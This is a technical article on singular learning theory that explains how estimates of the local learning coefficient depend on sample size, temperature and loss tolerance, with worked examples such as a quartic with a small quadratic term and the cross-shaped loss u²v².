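# Effective learning coefficients at finite sample size, temperature and loss tolerance

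## Learning coefficients and the limit that defines them

The learning coefficient measures how complex a statistical model is near a particular setting of its parameters. Roughly, the lower the coefficient, the more nearby settings do almost as well as that one. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s for models whose parameters are partly redundant, such as neural networks. In recent years researchers have estimated it for trained networks, mostly to follow how a network changes during training or to compare networks.

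The learning coefficient is defined by a limit in which the allowed excess of the loss over its minimum shrinks to zero. Measurements use a finite dataset and a sampler that moves a finite distance from the minimum, so each one applies at a particular scale. The value at that scale is an effective learning coefficient, and it can differ from the limiting value.

### Loss and low-loss volume

Suppose a model assigns probability p(y | x, w) to an output y given an input x, where w is a list of d parameters (for a network, its weights). The empirical loss on a dataset of n examples is the average of minus the log probability:

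L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

The usual cross-entropy loss has this form, as does mean squared error up to constants. A different draw of n examples would give a slightly different L_n. Averaging L_n over all possible draws gives the population loss L(w), which L_n approaches as n grows. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) stresses that the coefficient belongs to the population loss, because what counts as "low loss" should not depend on which examples were drawn. In practice, only L_n is available.

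Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L. We consider only parameters in a fixed ball around w*, small enough that the loss nowhere drops below L(w*) inside it. The excess loss of a parameter w is K(w) = L(w) − L(w*). For a loss tolerance ε, the low-loss volume V(ε) is the volume of the set of parameters in the ball with K(w) < ε. In the Bayesian setting the prior also weights this volume, but the exponents below stay the same as long as the prior is smooth and positive at w*.

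With one parameter, the volume V(ε) is a length. If K(w) = w², the tolerance ε admits every w with |w| < ε^(1/2), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2). If K(w) = w⁴, it admits every w with |w| < ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). Dividing ε by 10,000 shrinks the first volume by a factor of 100 but the second only by a factor of 10. The exponents 1/2 and 1/4 are the learning coefficients of the two minima, and the flatter minimum, that of w⁴, has the lower coefficient.

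Near an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d parameters, the excess loss is approximately c_1w_1² + … + c_dw_d² in suitable coordinates, with every c_i positive. The low-loss set is then an ellipsoid with half-widths (ε/c_i)^(1/2), and its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The curvatures c_i affect the constant of proportionality but not the exponent.

Regular models typically have bowls of this kind. A model is regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and if its Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. A neural network easily fails both conditions. For example, when a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. At such points the loss has no curvature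 in some directions, and the low-loss volume shrinks more slowly than d/2 implies.

### The general law

Watanabe found the form that replaces ε^(d/2). As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0, a positive rational number λ and a positive integer m. The exponent λ is the limiting learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The integer m is its multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the version restricted to a ball around one minimum and named it the local learning coefficient, or LLC. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1. In a singular model with a positive prior, λ is at most d/2 and often far below it. An equivalent statement, which Watanabe (2022) gives in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, is that λ is the limit of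 log V(ε) / log ε as ε goes to zero.

An example with two parameters illustrates the multiplicity m. Let K(u, v) = u²v² on the square where u and v both run from −1 to 1. K is at its minimum along both axes, and the area where |uv| < ε^(1/2) is 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log 1/ε). The exponent is 1/2, as for a single squared parameter, but there is an extra logarithm because two directions tie for the smallest exponent, so m = 2.

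Few loss functions are simple products like this one. The theory therefore relies on Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, which guarantees a change of coordinates that turns any analytic K into a product of powers. The change also introduces a volume factor, which is itself a product of powers. If a coordinate u_j appears in K with power 2k_j and in the volume factor with power h_j, its exponent is (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest exponent is λ, and m is the number of coordinates in one chart that attain it.

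Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, carries this out for a small neural network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Substituting c = ab(bs − 1), where s is a new variable, turns ab + c into ab²s and the excess loss into a²b⁴(1 + s²), with volume factor |ab²|. The coordinate a has exponent (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and b has (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The other coordinate charts needed to cover the minimum give no smaller exponent, so λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three parameters.

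In terms of information, restricting a parameter to the low-loss set takes about −log₂ V(ε) bits, up to a constant, so when m = 1, each halving of an already small tolerance requires λ more bits.

One reason to take the limit, rather than use V(ε) at some sensible tolerance, is that the volume depends on how the model is parameterized. Rescaling a network's weights in a way that leaves its function unchanged changes V(ε) at every ε. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates near w* multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, and constants do not affect the exponent as ε goes to zero. The proof needs the limit, so it does not apply to a number measured at a fixed tolerance.

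### Free energy, model choice and generalization

The coefficient matters to Bayesian statistics because it controls the free energy, which is minus the log of the probability that a model gives to the whole dataset, averaged over its prior φ:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Watanabe's expansion for large n is

F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where w* minimizes the population loss and O(1) stands for a random term that stays bounded in probability. A rough argument shows where λ comes from. Take out the factor exp(−nL_n(w*)) and ignore sampling noise. What remains under the integral is exp(−nK(w)), which is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n and negligible where it is well above. The integral is therefore about V(1/n), or c n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm supplies the second and third terms. More data means a stricter tolerance, in other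 words, and the limit in the definition of λ corresponds to n going to infinity.

Bayesian model selection selects the model with the lower free energy. In a regular model, the complexity penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion, which counts every parameter, even redundant ones. The general penalty is λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient, and it is smaller when parameters are redundant. The trade-off between fit and this penalty depends on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a loss lower by 0.01 per example than another, but a learning coefficient higher by 10. At n = 1,000, its extra penalty is about 69 and its gain in fit is only 10, so the simpler solution has the lower free energy. At n = 10,000, the extra penalty is about 92 and the gain is 100, so the more complex solution has the lower free energy.

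The link to generalization follows almost at once. On average, the free energy at n + 1 examples minus the free energy at n is exactly the loss of the Bayesian prediction on a new example. Since λ log n grows by about λ/n per example, Watanabe obtains an expected loss of

L(w*) + λ/n + o(1/n)

With 10,000 examples, a learning coefficient of 50 adds 0.005 to the expected loss. This holds for the global coefficient, where the ball covers the whole parameter space, and for predictions that average over the posterior distribution. Gradient descent instead produces a single setting of the parameters. Lau and colleagues suspect that it also favours low-λ solutions, but say that theorists have rigorously established the coefficient's role only for Bayesian learning.

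These results require an analytic loss, a bounded parameter space, and a log-likelihood ratio that satisfies a condition called relatively finite variance. This condition holds if some parameter reproduces the true data distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is to assume for networks trained on real data. Their local version of the expansion also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good minimum in its ball.

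### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Measuring V(ε) directly is infeasible in millions of dimensions, and exact values of λ are known for only a few families of models. λ can instead be estimated by constructing a distribution that has λ as one of its parameters, sampling from it, and solving for λ from the sample average. The online guide *learning coefficient estimation the details* describes this as a method of moments. If V(ε) were exactly cε^λ, and we drew parameters with probability proportional to exp(−tK(w)) for some number t, their excess losses would have a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)exp(−tε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/t, so multiplying the average excess loss by t gives an estimate of λ.

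Lau and colleagues adapted the idea to large networks. They sample from what we may call the tempered local posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The inverse temperature β scales the influence of the data. At β = 1 the first term is the ordinary likelihood, and a smaller β lets the samples reach higher losses. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, following Watanabe's theory. The exponent depends on n and β only through their product nβ, which corresponds to t above. The second term is a Gaussian centred on w* that keeps the samples from moving to another minimum. Its localization strength is γ, and this term alone would keep each parameter within about 1/√γ of its starting value. Some papers, such as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), write the same term with a variance, which equals 1/γ.

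The LLC estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ × (mean of L_n over the samples − L_n(w*))

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. Each step follows the gradient of the exponent, computed on a small batch of examples, and adds Gaussian noise. With small enough steps, the points SGLD visits approximate draws from the tempered local posterior.

This recipe departs from the definition by using the empirical loss in place of the population loss and, usually, a trained checkpoint in place of the true minimum. With small batches, the sampler is also no longer formally guaranteed to be unbiased, as Furman and Lau note, so they checked it by experiment. In a small network with two hidden layers of twenty units, SGLD agreed closely with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. They also tested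 the estimator on deep linear networks (stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them), for which Miki Aoyagi had recently derived the exact global coefficient. The estimates tracked the theoretical values up to 100 million parameters. This is good evidence that the procedure can recover a known λ, but it does not automatically carry over to ordinary nonlinear networks, where nobody has an exact value to compare with.

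The Gaussian also leaves a theoretical gap. The sampled distribution has its own free energy expansion, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient of log n in that expansion equals λ under suitable conditions on γ. Their experiments agreed with the conjecture.

Even if the equality holds, it concerns large n, while each run of the sampler uses a single value of nβ, which need not be large. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) includes a sweep of 49,588 estimates over training checkpoints on synthetic bracket strings, all at nβ = 1.77, with γ ranging from 0.012 for a single attention head (one small component of a transformer) to 0.1 for the full model. Ignoring the Gaussian, a parameter with an excess loss of 1 still has 17% of the minimum's probability density at this nβ.

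Even when nβ is large, the correct target for a measurement can differ from the limiting learning coefficient. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) finds that for the cross-shaped example u²v², whose limiting coefficient is exactly 1/2, the correct target at nβ = 10,000 is still below 1/2. Cai therefore reserves λ for the limit and treats the quantity measured along a training run as a finite-scale observable. This leaves the question of what quantity the estimator returns, since it does not take the limit that defines λ.

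## The learning coefficient at a finite scale

The estimator returns the slope of the free energy against log t at a single value of t, where t = nβ is the factor that multiplies the loss in the sampled distribution. We call t the resolution because a larger t penalizes smaller excess losses. The limiting learning coefficient λ is the limit of this slope as t goes to infinity.

### Two slopes

If V(ε) were exactly cε^λ, a plot of log V against log ε would be a straight line of slope λ. In most landscapes the plot bends, and the slope depends on the tolerance:

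λ_V(ε) = d log V / d log ε

If λ_V(ε) is 30, reducing the tolerance ε by 0.1% removes about 3% of the low-loss volume. As ε goes to zero, λ_V(ε) tends to λ.

A sampler has no sharp cutoff at ε, since its weight exp(−tK) declines smoothly. The matching function is the free energy

F(t) = −log ∫ exp(−tK(w)) φ(w) dw

where φ is the localized prior, in practice the Gaussian of strength γ scaled to integrate to 1. V(ε) uses the same weighting. The effective learning coefficient at resolution t is

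λ(t) = dF / d log t

The blog post *memorization generalization in practice* points out that physicists make the same distinction between microcanonical quantities, which fix the energy, and canonical ones, which fix the temperature.

The link to the estimator takes three steps. Write Z(t) for the integral, so that F = −log Z. Since d/d log t is t times d/dt, the slope is −tZ′(t)/Z(t). Differentiating under the integral sign brings down a factor of −K, which gives

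λ(t) = t × ∫ K exp(−tK) φ dw / ∫ exp(−tK) φ dw

The ratio of integrals is the average of K over the tempered local posterior, so λ(t) is t times the mean excess loss. The LLC estimate measures the excess relative to the checkpoint's loss, so it agrees with λ(t) if the sampler is accurate and the checkpoint's loss equals the loss at the minimum. This holds at every t and doesn't require an analytic loss. It also holds for the empirical loss, except that the slope then describes the landscape of one dataset.

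Errors in the reference loss matter more as t grows toward the limit. If the checkpoint's loss is above the minimum by δ, the estimate is too low by tδ. A δ of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 10 at t = 1,000 and by 100 at t = 10,000.

Because λ(t) is a slope, the free energy is the area under it. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (SLT is singular learning theory) notes in a footnote that integrating estimates made at different scales recovers the full free energy. Suppose that λ(t) is 20 from t = 1 to t = 1,000 and 50 after that. Between t = 1 and t = 10,000 the free energy rises by 20 × 6.9 + 50 × 2.3, or about 253. Multiplying the limiting coefficient by log t would give 461. Watanabe's expansion is still correct, because its bounded term accounts for the difference of about 207. That term stays constant as t grows further, but at t = 10,000 it is nearly half the size of the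 main term. So when choosing between models at a realistic sample size, the whole curve up to that size matters.

### Which tolerances a temperature selects

The two slopes are related exactly. Group the parameters by excess loss: the prior volume with excess loss between ε and ε + dε is V′(ε)dε. Then

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−tε) V′(ε) dε = t ∫ exp(−tε) V(ε) dε

where the second form comes from integration by parts. The same grouping turns the integral of K exp(−tK) into ∫ ε exp(−tε) V′(ε) dε, and by the definition of λ_V, εV′(ε) equals λ_V(ε)V(ε). Dividing the second integral by the first and multiplying by t gives

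λ(t) = ∫ λ_V(ε) V(ε) exp(−tε) dε / ∫ V(ε) exp(−tε) dε

So λ(t) is a weighted average of λ_V(ε), with weight V(ε)exp(−tε). Very small tolerances get little weight because they contain little volume, and large ones get little because of the exponential. The weight peaks where the derivative of log V(ε) − tε is zero, that is, where

ε = λ_V(ε)/t

If the coefficient changes slowly, this is close to λ(t)/t, the mean excess loss of the samples. An experimenter can therefore estimate the tolerance a run has probed from how far the sampled losses lie above the reference on average.

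The width of the band also depends on the coefficient. For an exact power law, the weight is a gamma distribution whose standard deviation is 1/√(λ + 1) times its mean. This ratio is about 10% for a coefficient of 100 and 82% for a coefficient of 1/2. A run on a large network usually averages over a narrow band of tolerances, while the same procedure on a one-parameter example averages over a wide one.

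Fixing t therefore doesn't fix the tolerance. At t = 1,000, a network with a coefficient of 5 is measured near an excess loss of 0.005, and one with a coefficient of 500 near 0.5. At an excess of 0.5, the model gives correct answers, in geometric average, only 61% of the probability it gave them at the minimum, so this is a loose standard for "nearly optimal". Measuring the second network near 0.005 would require t = 100,000, assuming that its coefficient stayed at 500. In some landscapes the equation for the peak has more than one solution. The samples may then divide between two levels of loss, and the estimate mixes the coefficients of both.

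Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the local learning coefficient unchanged in the limit, but it can change the coefficient measured at a finite scale. Doubling the loss turns λ(t) into λ(2t), which moves the measurement along the curve and gives the same result only where the curve is flat. This answers a good objection from a reader of *memorization generalization in practice*, who questioned talk of a temperature-dependent coefficient because changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant. That premise is true, but the coefficient is guaranteed to stay the same only in the limit. Changing the units of the loss also moves the measurement. A loss in bits is 1.44 times the same loss in nats, so an unchanged nβ corresponds to a slightly finer scale.

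### Mean, variance and a test for a plateau

A second estimator computes a coefficient from the same samples by multiplying the variance of the loss by t². Imai proposed it in 2019, and Cai builds on it. It needs no reference loss, since adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance. Imai proved that it also converges to λ under the usual assumptions.

At a finite t the two estimators have different targets. Write M(t) for the mean excess loss, so that λ(t) = tM(t). Differentiating M with respect to t gives minus the variance of K, and the product rule then gives

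dλ/d log t = tM(t) − t²Var(K)

or, rearranged,

t²Var(K) = λ(t) − dλ(t)/d log t

The variance-based estimate is lower than the mean-based one where the coefficient rises with t, and higher where it falls. If λ(t) is 40 and is rising by 6 per unit of ln t, the variance-based estimate is 34.

Cai gives an example in which the mean-based and variance-based estimates have opposite signs. The loss is linear with gradient g, and the localizing Gaussian has radius h. The samples drift downhill, so their average loss is below the checkpoint's, and the mean-based estimate is −t²h²‖g‖². The variance-based estimate is +t²h²‖g‖². The identity explains the difference, because the derivative of a quantity proportional to t² with respect to log t is twice that quantity. A linear loss has no minimum, so neither estimate describes one.

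The two estimates agree at a given t exactly when λ(t) has zero slope there. If they agree over a range of t, λ(t) is constant over that range, forming a plateau. Agreement at a single t is not enough, because λ(t) could just have a local maximum there. The test needs no extra sampling at each t, but it does need a correct reference loss and, if the losses are computed on small batches, a correction for batch noise.

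Slow drift is harder to detect. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives the large-t form of the mean-based estimate,

λ(t) ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log t

where m is the multiplicity. With m = 2 and t = 10,000, the estimate is about 0.11 below λ. The slope of λ(t) there is only 1/(log t)², or 0.012, so the two estimates nearly agree with each other while both remain well short of the limit. An error of 0.11 is trivial for a coefficient in the hundreds and serious for a coefficient of 1/2.

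*A Basin-Selection Perspective* recommends correcting this by measuring at several temperatures, plotting the estimates against 1/log t, fitting a straight line and extending it to 1/log t = 0. This is sensible if every temperature in the sweep is in the range where the formula holds. If λ(t) is still changing for some other reason, the line's value at zero need not be close to λ.

### The thermodynamic version

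Physicists had a version of the effective coefficient several years before anyone estimated it locally in large networks. In *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, LaMont and Wiggins (2017) treat the sample size N as an inverse temperature, the average negative log-likelihood as the energy of a state, and the prior as the density of states. Many parameter values are plausible when there are few observations, just as many states are accessible in a hot system, but as observations accumulate, only values close to the best one remain plausible.

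The average energy U is then the growth of the free energy per observation, or the expected loss on a new one. The analogue of heat capacity is what LaMont and Wiggins call the learning capacity:

C = −N² ∂U/∂N

C measures how quickly predictions improve as data accumulate. Since U is already a derivative of the free energy, C involves a second derivative and so matches the variance-based coefficient. If we ignore the randomness of the data and replace N with t, C is exactly t²Var(K).

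For a regular model with d parameters, C tends to d/2. This is the statistical counterpart of the equipartition theorem, which says that each harmonic degree of freedom of a classical system contributes 1/2 to the heat capacity in natural units. For a singular model, C tends to Watanabe's λ, which is why Furman and Lau describe λ as a low-temperature specific heat.

Equipartition fails in many physical systems, because some degrees of freedom stop contributing at certain temperatures. Physicists call this freezing out, and LaMont and Wiggins find the same thing in statistical models. One of their examples is a normal distribution with d unknown means and a prior worth N_0 observations. Its learning capacity is

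C = (d/2) / (1 + N_0/N)²

When N = N_0, the capacity is 25% of d/2, and the corresponding mean-based coefficient, which has the same formula without the square, is 50% of d/2. At N = 9N_0 they are 81% and 90%, so the gap between them narrows as the curve flattens.

In another example, the data are lifetimes from a mixture of two chemical species that decay at different rates, and the model has three free parameters. With 100 observations, LaMont and Wiggins compute a learning capacity of 1.5 when both species are equally common, as equipartition predicts. When one species is absent, its decay rate has no effect on the data, and the capacity is 0.61, not far above the 0.5 of a one-parameter model.

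Freezing can also happen at large sample sizes. LaMont and Wiggins take a normal distribution with variance 15 whose mean must be a whole number in each of D dimensions. While the uncertainty about the mean is much larger than 1, the whole numbers are effectively a continuum, and the capacity is D/2. Once the uncertainty is much smaller than 1, only one value remains plausible and the capacity falls to zero. They also find models whose capacity at finite N is above d/2, so the upper bound on λ doesn't apply to effective coefficients.

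Sample size and inverse temperature aren't fully interchangeable. Adding an observation changes the empirical loss, whereas changing β on a fixed dataset only changes the weight on that loss. In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) measured the capacity of deep networks by training them on datasets of different sizes. They point out that when β varies separately from N, the average energy is no longer the test loss, and they equate the capacity with λ only as N goes to infinity. C(N) and λ(t) therefore share a limit, but there is no general reason for them to match before reaching it.

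### A dimension defined at one scale

Another approach makes the scale part of the definition. Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, start from the fact that n observations determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n. They imagine covering the parameter space with cubes of that size, with the Fisher information matrix as the measure of distance, and ask how the number of cubes compares with what a space of a given dimension would need. The box-counting dimension of a fractal uses the same idea but takes the cube size to zero. Their effective dimension at scale n is

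2 log[average over θ of √det(I + (n/2π)F̂(θ))] / log(n/2π)

where F̂ is the Fisher matrix, rescaled so that its trace averages d, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose for simplicity that F̂ is the same everywhere. A direction with eigenvalue s then contributes log(1 + ns/2π)/log(n/2π) to the dimension. At n = 10,000, an eigenvalue of 1 counts as one full dimension, an eigenvalue of 0.001 as 0.13 of one, and an eigenvalue of a millionth as practically nothing.

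The effective dimension need not increase steadily with n, although Berezniuk and colleagues expect it to over wide ranges of n. If the Fisher matrix is nondegenerate, the effective dimension tends to d as n grows, but it does so slowly when the matrix's eigenvalues are very unequal. In their simulations of simple neural networks, it was considerably smaller than d even for large n.

Half of this dimension resembles λ(t) and is less likely to be mistaken for a limit, but the two differ in three important ways. First, the dimension is a ratio of logarithms rather than a slope, so it averages over all the coarser scales. At n = 10,000, the direction with eigenvalue 0.001 contributes 0.13 of a dimension to the ratio but would contribute 0.61 to the corresponding slope. Second, the dimension averages over the whole parameter space, so a special point where the Fisher matrix loses rank hardly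 affects it, while a local coefficient measured at that point could be much lower. Third, the Fisher matrix only captures quadratic behaviour, so the dimension can't distinguish a loss that grows like w⁴ from one that grows like w⁶.

### What one estimate establishes

The case against reading an LLC estimate directly as λ has three premises:

1. With an accurate sampler and the right reference loss, the estimator returns λ(t) at the t of that run.

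2. λ(t) is guaranteed to equal λ only in the limit as t goes to infinity.

3. Every run uses a finite t.

An estimate therefore measures how fast the low-loss volume shrinks over one band of tolerances, and showing that this rate equals λ requires further evidence.

The first premise is the algebra above, which requires a good sampler and the right reference loss. If either condition fails, that only adds another reason for doubt. The second premise rests on the form of Watanabe's theorem. As *From Global to Local* (2025) restates it, the theorem covers any inverse temperature β = β_0/log n with β_0 positive, and its guarantee applies as n grows. At a fixed n, doubling β_0 doubles t, and the theorem permits both choices. If they give different answers, at most one of the answers can be λ.

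The third premise is clear from the recipe, since the experimenter chooses n, β and γ, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) lists them as such settings. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective*, estimates for a single trained model varied by orders of magnitude when only γ and the sampler's step size changed. Some of that variation may be sampling error rather than a real change of scale, but either way, none of those estimates can be taken as λ without an argument.

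The three premises still allow the gap to be small in practice, as it evidently was in Furman and Lau's deep linear networks. *Learning zero* takes the opposite view of most other networks. It accepts the estimate as a sound measurement at its own scale, but denies that the estimate mainly reflects a singularity "in any cases of interest". This claim about particular landscapes needs evidence about those landscapes.

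Looking for a plateau is a natural first step, but finding one doesn't establish the coefficient's limiting value. In the whole-number example, the coefficient is D/2 over one range of sample sizes and zero in the limit. *memorization generalization in practice* predicts several plateaus for simple networks, one for each group of internal mechanisms that are about equally efficient at reducing the loss. If that is right, a plateau we find may not be the last one.

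More measurements at ordinary resolutions also cannot establish that a plateau equals λ. If two loss functions differ by at most δ everywhere, their free energies at resolution t differ by at most tδ. For example, the free energies of w⁴ and w⁴ + 10⁻⁹w², with w between −1 and 1, differ by less than 0.00001 at t = 10,000, yet their limiting coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2 respectively. Reading a plateau as λ therefore also requires a reason to think that no such small term changes the coefficient at finer scales. That reason has to come from knowledge of the model, such as Aoyagi's exact calculation for deep linear networks.

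## How the coefficient changes with scale in solvable examples

The effective coefficient can rise or fall as the scale gets finer. In the solvable examples below, it rises when a constraint that was too weak to matter at coarser scales starts to confine the parameters, or when a logarithmic correction fades. It falls when a small but very flat region comes to contain most of the remaining low-loss volume. We know the limit in each example, so we can compute how far a finite-scale value is from it.

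### A quartic with a small quadratic term

Take a single parameter with K(w) = aw² + w⁴, where a is small and positive. With s = √(a² + 4ε), the condition K(w) < ε becomes w² < (s − a)/2, so the low-loss length is

V(ε) = 2√((s − a)/2)

Differentiating log V with respect to log ε gives

λ_V(ε) = ε / (s(s − a)) = ¼(1 + a/s)

where the second form uses (s − a)(s + a) = 4ε. The coefficient is 0.278 at ε = 20a², 1/3 at 2a² and 0.458 at 0.11a², and it tends to 1/2.

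The quadratic and quartic terms of the loss are equal at w² = a, where each contributes a². When the tolerance is far above a², the low-loss set extends well past that point, so the quartic term determines where the set ends and the coefficient is close to 1/4. When the tolerance is far below a², the quadratic term determines where the set ends, so the coefficient approaches 1/2 as the tolerance goes to zero, however small a > 0 is.

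For a sampler with weak localization, λ(t) depends on a and t only through a√t. It is about 0.27 at t = 0.01/a², 0.37 at t = 1/a² and 0.49 at t = 100/a², so the increase is spread over roughly four orders of magnitude in t. For w⁴ + 10⁻⁹w², where a = 10⁻⁹, the coefficient stays within 0.02 of 1/4 up to t = 10¹⁶.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same example with c² in place of a. (They print the crossover as c^(1/4), but the two terms balance at a loss of order c⁴.) They regard a trained network as an algorithm plus noise that isn't worth interpreting, and they keep ε finite so that parameter settings that differ only in the noise count as equivalent. By this standard, 1/4 is the right coefficient for w⁴ + 10⁻⁹w² at any practical tolerance, and the limit of 1/2 reflects a detail too small to matter.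 They also replace the training loss with the mean squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the original network, and call twice the resulting coefficient the effective parameter count. They leave the choice of ε open, but suggest that for several networks trained on one task, it could be about the size of the variance between training runs.

The blog post *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* argues that small terms of this kind are unavoidable. According to the post, a network with any randomness never has an exactly singular minimum, so the limiting coefficient is uninformative and only finite-temperature values are useful. If so, every real network resembles the example with *a* > 0, and the open question is how small *a* is.

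### Many curvatures of different sizes

A landscape with no singularity at all can also have a coefficient that changes over many orders of magnitude. Suppose

K(w) = ½(a_1w_1² + … + a_dw_d²)

with positive curvatures a_i and the localizing Gaussian centred on the minimum. The tempered local posterior is then Gaussian too. Its precision (inverse variance) in direction i is ta_i + γ, where ta_i comes from the loss and γ from the localization. The mean of w_i² is therefore 1/(ta_i + γ), and t times the mean excess loss is

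λ(t) = ½ Σ ta_i/(ta_i + γ)

A direction contributes nearly 1/2 once the loss confines it much more tightly than the Gaussian does, and almost nothing while the Gaussian is the tighter of the two. This is a version of the freezing out that LaMont and Wiggins describe. With curvatures of 1, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ and γ = 1, the contributions are:

| t | From a = 1 | From a = 10⁻³ | From a = 10⁻⁶ | λ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
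| 10² | 0.495 | 0.045 | 0.00005 | 0.54 |
| 10⁴ | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.005 | 0.96 |
| 10⁶ | 0.500 | 0.4995 | 0.250 | 1.25 |
| 10⁸ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 1.495 |

The limit is 3/2, since this is a regular model with three parameters. The curve flattens twice as it rises toward this limit. Near t = 30, the coefficient is 0.50 and rises by only 0.03 per unit of ln t, so the variance-based estimate would be 0.47. An experimenter who measured only near this point could easily mistake 1/2 for the limit. The curve flattens again near t = 30,000, where the coefficient is 1.00.

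These plateaus exist because the curvatures are a factor of 1,000 apart. If curvatures fill the whole range, there are no plateaus. Suppose that a_i = i^(−q) for some q above 1, and let N = (t/γ)^(1/q). Direction N is the one where the loss and the Gaussian are equally tight. The term for direction i becomes 1/(1 + (i/N)^q), and when N is large we can replace the sum by an integral:

λ(t) ≈ (N/2) ∫ dx/(1 + x^q) = (π/2q) / sin(π/q) × (t/γ)^(1/q)

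where x runs from zero to infinity. The coefficient now grows as a power of t. With q = 2 and γ = 1 it is about 78 at t = 10⁴ and 785 at t = 10⁶. If the model has a million parameters, its limiting coefficient is 500,000, so the value at t = 10⁶ is 0.16% of the limit. The growth slows only when t approaches the reciprocal of the smallest curvature, here 10¹², and even at that point the coefficient is 79% of the limit.

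Comparing the mean-based and variance-based estimates makes this kind of growth easy to detect. The slope of λ(t) against log t is λ(t)/q, so the variance-based estimate is 1 − 1/q times the mean-based one. For q = 2, the variance-based estimate is half the mean-based one at every t in this range.

*Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (Banerjee, 2025) derives the same growth law from information theory. In a Gaussian model, the information that the data provide about the parameters is, in the present notation, ½ Σ log(1 + ta_i/γ), which equals the free energy F(t) of the quadratic landscape. The paper shows that the slope of twice this quantity against log t is the "degrees of freedom" of ridge regression, a standard measure of how many parameters a penalized fit effectively uses. So for a quadratic landscape, 2λ(t) is a quantity statisticians already use for regressions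 with correlated inputs, and it has no special connection with singularities.

The coefficient's growth depends on how quickly the curvatures decrease. Banerjee proves that the number of eigenvalues above each threshold determines how fast the information grows. It grows as a power of n for a power-law spectrum, but only as a power of log n when the eigenvalues decrease exponentially. If a_i = e^(−i) and γ = 1, λ(t) is close to ½ log t, with values of about 4.4 at t = 10⁴ and 9.0 at t = 10⁸. A small tanh network in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* also has a coefficient that keeps growing with log t, for a related reason.

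Power-law spectra are a realistic case. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the curvatures of well-trained deep networks approximately follow a power law, apart from about ten outliers. On a quadratic landscape with such a spectrum, the coefficient would not plateau until t was large enough to resolve the smallest curvatures.

*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) tests how much of a real estimate the quadratic formula explains, using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a weight matrix and adds to it a product BA of two thin matrices. The number of columns of B, called the rank, limits how complicated the added matrix can be. In one experiment, Ferry, Monod and Yano generated data from a known update to a layer of a frozen random network, then compared several estimators with a quadratic prediction for the same temperature.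 When the true update and the LoRA matrices both had rank 2, every estimator agreed with the prediction in every layer. When the true update had rank 1 and the LoRA matrices had rank 8, the estimates were far above the prediction.

The surplus ranks explain the gap. At the solution that Ferry and colleagues analyse, the surplus parts of B and A are both zero, and the output depends on them only through their product. The loss therefore has no curvature in those directions, and the quadratic formula assigns them zero. They still add to the coefficient because they affect the loss at higher order. In experiments with real data, most estimates agreed with the quadratic prediction when a small network adapted to rotated digits, but the prediction didn't account for all of the estimates on RoBERTa, a language model.

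### Two valleys that cross

For the cross-shaped loss K(u, v) = u²v², now restricted to the unit square, the low-loss area is ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), and taking the slope gives

λ_V(ε) = 1/2 − 1/(2 + log(1/ε))

The coefficient is 0.411 at a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.451 at ε = 10⁻⁸. It comes within 0.01 of its limit, 1/2, only when ε falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

Dividing the square into vertical strips, each ending e times as far from the line u = 0 as the one before, shows where the logarithm comes from. Each strip is e times as wide as the one before, but the low-loss range of v is only 1/e as long, so all the strips between u = ε^(1/2) and u = 1 contain the same low-loss area, ε^(1/2). There are ½ log(1/ε) of them. Reducing ε shrinks the area in each strip but adds strips, so the total area shrinks more slowly than ε^(1/2) and the coefficient is below 1/2. Each added strip increases the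 total by a smaller proportion than the last, so the coefficient rises as ε falls.

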